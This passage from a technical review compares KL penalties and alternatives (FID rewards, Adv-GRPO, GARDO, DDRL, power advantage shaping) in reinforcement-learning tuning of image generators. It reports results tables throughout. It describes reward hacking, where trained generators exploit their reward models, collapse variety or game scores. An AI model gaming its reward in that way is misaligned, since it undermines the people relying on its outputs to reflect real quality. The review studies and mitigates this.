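*Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* reports the most detailed test on a token-based image generator. Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis trained LlamaGen-L, a model with about 340 million parameters that generates images of ImageNet categories. They wanted to reward variety directly, which scorers such as CLIP can't do because they rate each image separately. A set of near-identical images can therefore get the maximum score.

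They built the new reward from FID. To calculate it, an image-recognition network describes each picture with 2,048 numbers. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations of those numbers over the generated images, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the same for real ones, the simplified distance is

$$F = \|\mu_r - \mu\|^2 + \|\sigma_r - \sigma\|^2$$

The reward for an image is the distance between the generated set and real photographs calculated without the image, minus the same distance calculated with it. The reward is positive if the image makes the set more like real photographs.

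Suppose that one of the 2,048 numbers averages 0 for real photographs, and four generated images have values of 2, 1, 1 and −2. Their mean is 0.5, so the distance, considering only the means, is 0.5² = 0.25. Removing the image at −2 would raise the mean to 1.33 and the distance to 1.78, so that image's reward is the increase, 1.53. Removing the image at 2 would lower both the mean and the distance to 0, so its reward is −0.25. The reward favours an image that differs from the others in a way that brings the set's mean closer to that of real photographs. Because a single batch is too small for reliable statistics, Baran and colleagues blend each batch into a running average.

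They trained with this reward alone and also combined it with CLIP and HPSv2, using different KL weights.

| Rewards | KL weight | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 4.64 | 196.78 |
| FID only | 3 | 4.07 | 183.91 |
| FID only | 0 | 3.97 | 188.08 |
| CLIP, HPSv2 and FID | 3 | 3.83 | 215.90 |
| CLIP, HPSv2 and FID | 2 | 4.86 | 237.52 |
| CLIP, HPSv2 and FID | 1 | 5.83 | 273.69 |
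| CLIP, HPSv2 and FID | 0 | 10.14 | 342.91 |

When FID was the only reward, both measures were slightly better without the KL penalty. Baran and colleagues suggest that the reward itself regularises the generator, which makes sense because it already pulls the generator towards real images.

Once CLIP and HPSv2 were part of the reward, removing the KL penalty made FID more than twice as bad as before training, and even a KL weight of 1 did not keep FID at its original level. The FID reward therefore worked together with the penalty rather than replacing it, since training on CLIP and HPSv2 without the FID reward gave an FID of 6.21.

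Inception Score rose as FID got worse, which suggests a loss of variety more than of sharpness, as in AR-GRPO's run without a KL term. The weight of 3 is not comparable with the values near 0.01 in other studies. FID was also both a reward and a test here, which makes the result look better than it is. People compared the full system's pictures with the original model's, using the usual guidance, and found the new ones more realistic in 117 cases and the old ones in 102, with 41 ties, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

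All the runs lasted 600 iterations, so the table doesn't show whether an unpenalised run stopped after 100 would have had the same FID and Inception Score as a penalised run. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it would.

*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) compared three penalties on LlamaGen and Janus-7B: the textbook KL, the forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the trained model and the reference model with their average. On Janus-7B, the forward KL and Jensen–Shannon runs had almost identical scores. The textbook KL has a reputation for reducing variety, but on several measures it produced the greatest differences between images. This is further evidence that the direction of the KL is a poor guide to how varied the images will be.

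### Diffusion and flow models

There are more tests on diffusion and flow-matching models. Their KL term measures changes in the steps that refine the picture, so its weight doesn't mean the same thing as in an autoregressive model. The rewards and the ways of exploiting them are much the same.

*PRDP* (2024) reports a comparison in which a KL penalty appeared to prevent over-optimisation. It trained models on a reward for attractiveness alone, with the names of 45 animals as prompts. DDPO, an earlier method without a KL term, eventually produced similar images for every animal, while PRDP, which includes a KL term, still produced the right animals. The two methods differ in other ways, so the KL term may not fully explain the difference.

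In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3, a flow model, with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for flow models. They report that a large KL coefficient holds back learning, while a small one fails to stop reward hacking.

| Training | PickScore | Lettering accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
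| Adv-GRPO, their own method | 22.78 | 0.91 |

The penalty removed seven eighths of the gain in PickScore but only a third of the gain in lettering, so its effect varies greatly with the reward. This is evidence that the penalty can be too strong. The evidence that it can also be too weak is more limited, because the table has only one penalised setting. Mao and colleagues also judged the penalised model's pictures worse, but their human study compared Adv-GRPO with other systems and did not include the penalised model.

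Adv-GRPO keeps updating the reward model. Whenever generated images score higher on average than a set of good reference images, it trains the reward model to tell the two apart, which removes the advantage of whatever exploit raised the scores. In the human study, with PickScore as the reward, evaluators preferred the quality of Adv-GRPO's images to that of Flow-GRPO's in 70% of comparisons.

The KL penalty can change results on individual prompts while barely changing the average. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) tested two Flow-GRPO models, one trained with the penalty and one without, on 553 prompts, using 32 images for most comparisons. The average success rate was only 0.006 higher without the penalty. But on 117 prompts, the two models' success rates differed by more than 0.1. The model without the penalty did better on 62 of these, and the model with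 it did better on the other 55.

A difference of 0.1 is about three images in 32, so some of these cases are probably chance, but others are not. For "a cow and a horse", the original model succeeded 9 times out of 32. The penalised model succeeded 30 times and the unpenalised one 3 times, with nearly the same composition each time. The unpenalised model solved four other prompts at least 25 times each, while the penalised model almost never solved them. Ten prompts ended more than 0.1 below the original model without the penalty, compared with one with it. The penalty made training less likely to damage abilities the model already had, but also less likely to add new ones.

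*iADD* (2026) compared methods more fairly by measuring variety at a fixed reward and reward at a fixed variety. In its tests on a diffusion model, a KL term made reward hacking less likely, but iADD's own method did better without one.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers in this area since mid-2025. Two of the methods they describe for reducing reward hacking change the KL penalty instead of dropping it. GARDO applies the penalty to only some of the images, and DDRL ties it to a dataset.

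He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, argue that an image needs a penalty only if its reward is misleading. To find such images, they compare the training reward with two other scorers, ImageReward and a predictor of attractiveness. They calculate the share of the batch that each image beats on each scorer, then subtract the average of the other two shares from the training reward's share. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 20% and 30% on the other two has a gap of 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, which suggests that its reward is misleading. Only the images with the largest gaps, around 10%, get a KL penalty.

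GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current policy whenever the two differ too much, or after a set number of steps. A third change encourages variety by multiplying a good image's advantage by that image's distance from the most similar image in the group.

They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model with about 2.5 billion parameters, on either lettering or GenEval. The plain GRPO runs in the table do not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the two runs for each reward differ only in β. HPSv3, a newer version of the HPS preference model, was not used in training.

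| Training reward | Method | β | Score on that reward | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | – | 0.58 (lettering), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Lettering | GRPO | 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Lettering | GRPO | 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Lettering | GARDO | 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| GenEval | GRPO | 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | GRPO | 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
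| GenEval | GARDO | 0.04 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

These runs are the strongest evidence for using an ordinary KL penalty in image generation. Without the penalty, training on GenEval lowered HPSv3 by almost 3 points and variety by about a quarter. With β at 0.01, HPSv3 rose above its original value and variety barely changed, while the GenEval score still improved from 0.63 to 0.81.

GARDO reached the full GenEval score and produced more varied images than the original model, but its HPSv3 score fell below the original's, so it did not remove all the damage. As with Baran and colleagues' results, the runs were trained for the same number of steps but reached different scores, so an unpenalised run stopped at 0.81 might have looked just as good.

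He and colleagues also tested whether the KL penalty stops a model from learning new things. They trained on pictures of one to nine objects and then asked for pictures of ten or eleven.

| Method | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GRPO, β = 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
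| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The stronger KL penalty held back learning on all numbers. The weaker one greatly reduced performance on the numbers used in training but barely affected it on ten and eleven, which means that much of the unpenalised model's improvement did not carry over to larger numbers.

### Real data as the anchor

DDRL, the method in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (2025), does not compare the policy with a frozen model on the policy's own images. It adds the ordinary pretraining loss on a fixed set of real or synthetic images to the reinforcement learning objective. This amounts to a forward KL, with the dataset in place of the reference model:

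$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, \pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\ln \pi(x)] + \text{constant}$$

The constant doesn't depend on the policy, so reducing this divergence means making the images in the dataset more likely. The paper reports that the method resists reward hacking in image and video experiments that used more than a million H100 GPU-hours.

Training on real data also helped in Lu and colleagues' translation game and in VA-π. In theory, though, it penalises artefacts only weakly, as the forward KL does. If a policy still produces every kind of real image but 30% of its samples are garbled, each real image has 0.7 times its former probability. This raises the loss by −ln 0.7, or about 0.36 nats per real image, however absurd the garbled images are. DDRL was tested on diffusion models, so its value for models that generate image tokens is unknown.

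### Fixing the advantage instead

Part of the damage may come from GRPO's normalisation, which turns tiny differences in reward into full-sized advantages. When He and colleagues trained on lettering without dividing by the standard deviation, and with no KL penalty, the model's HPSv3 score was 8.32 instead of 8.11 and its variety score was 19.37 instead of 18.15. Both were still well below the original model's values.

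In *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) subtract the group's mean from each reward and raise the size of the difference to a power above 1, keeping its sign. With a power of 2, a difference three times as large counts nine times as much, so small and possibly meaningless differences have little influence. They then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, not of the images for one prompt.

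Changing the advantage gave a GenEval score of 0.67 on FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion parameters, compared with 0.54 for the standard method under the same rewards. On the much smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, the scores were 0.53 and 0.51. So at least on some models, this change can prevent damage that a stronger KL penalty might only limit.

### Cost, and the missing test on text

The KL penalty is easy to add because it needs only one frozen copy of the model and an extra calculation for each sample. GARDO also needs two more scorers, Adv-GRPO needs reference images and a scorer that keeps training, and DDRL needs a dataset. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) still uses a plain penalty to preserve what the model learned in pretraining and to limit the fall in entropy. It sets β to 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them because, according to the paper, editing is more prone to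 collapse.

Finding the right weight can take a lot of compute, though. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a weight of 10 worked well for the diffusion model SDXL but made the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1, break down. Each setting took a separate 32-hour run on an H100 chip.

Most of the models in these tests are small by current standards. The direct comparisons with and without a penalty on image tokens used LlamaGen models with about 110 and 340 million parameters. The exception is Ma and colleagues' partial test on Janus-Pro-7B, which dropped the penalty only for groups with tied scores. Among language models, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence. If image generators behave the same way, results from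 small models may carry over to larger ones, but nobody has tested this.

The larger gap is in the evidence about text quality. No one has reported a test that varies β, the weight of the KL penalty, and measures how well image generators such as ReasonGen-R1 write their text plans. In other settings, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty but measured quality with the gold reward model, whose single overall score doesn't separate grammar from content. GX-Chen and colleagues varied β on a task whose only correct answers were 1 and 2. Moratelli, Caffagni and colleagues varied β in captioning and compared the results with human captions, but they used DiCO rather than ordinary reinforcement learning.
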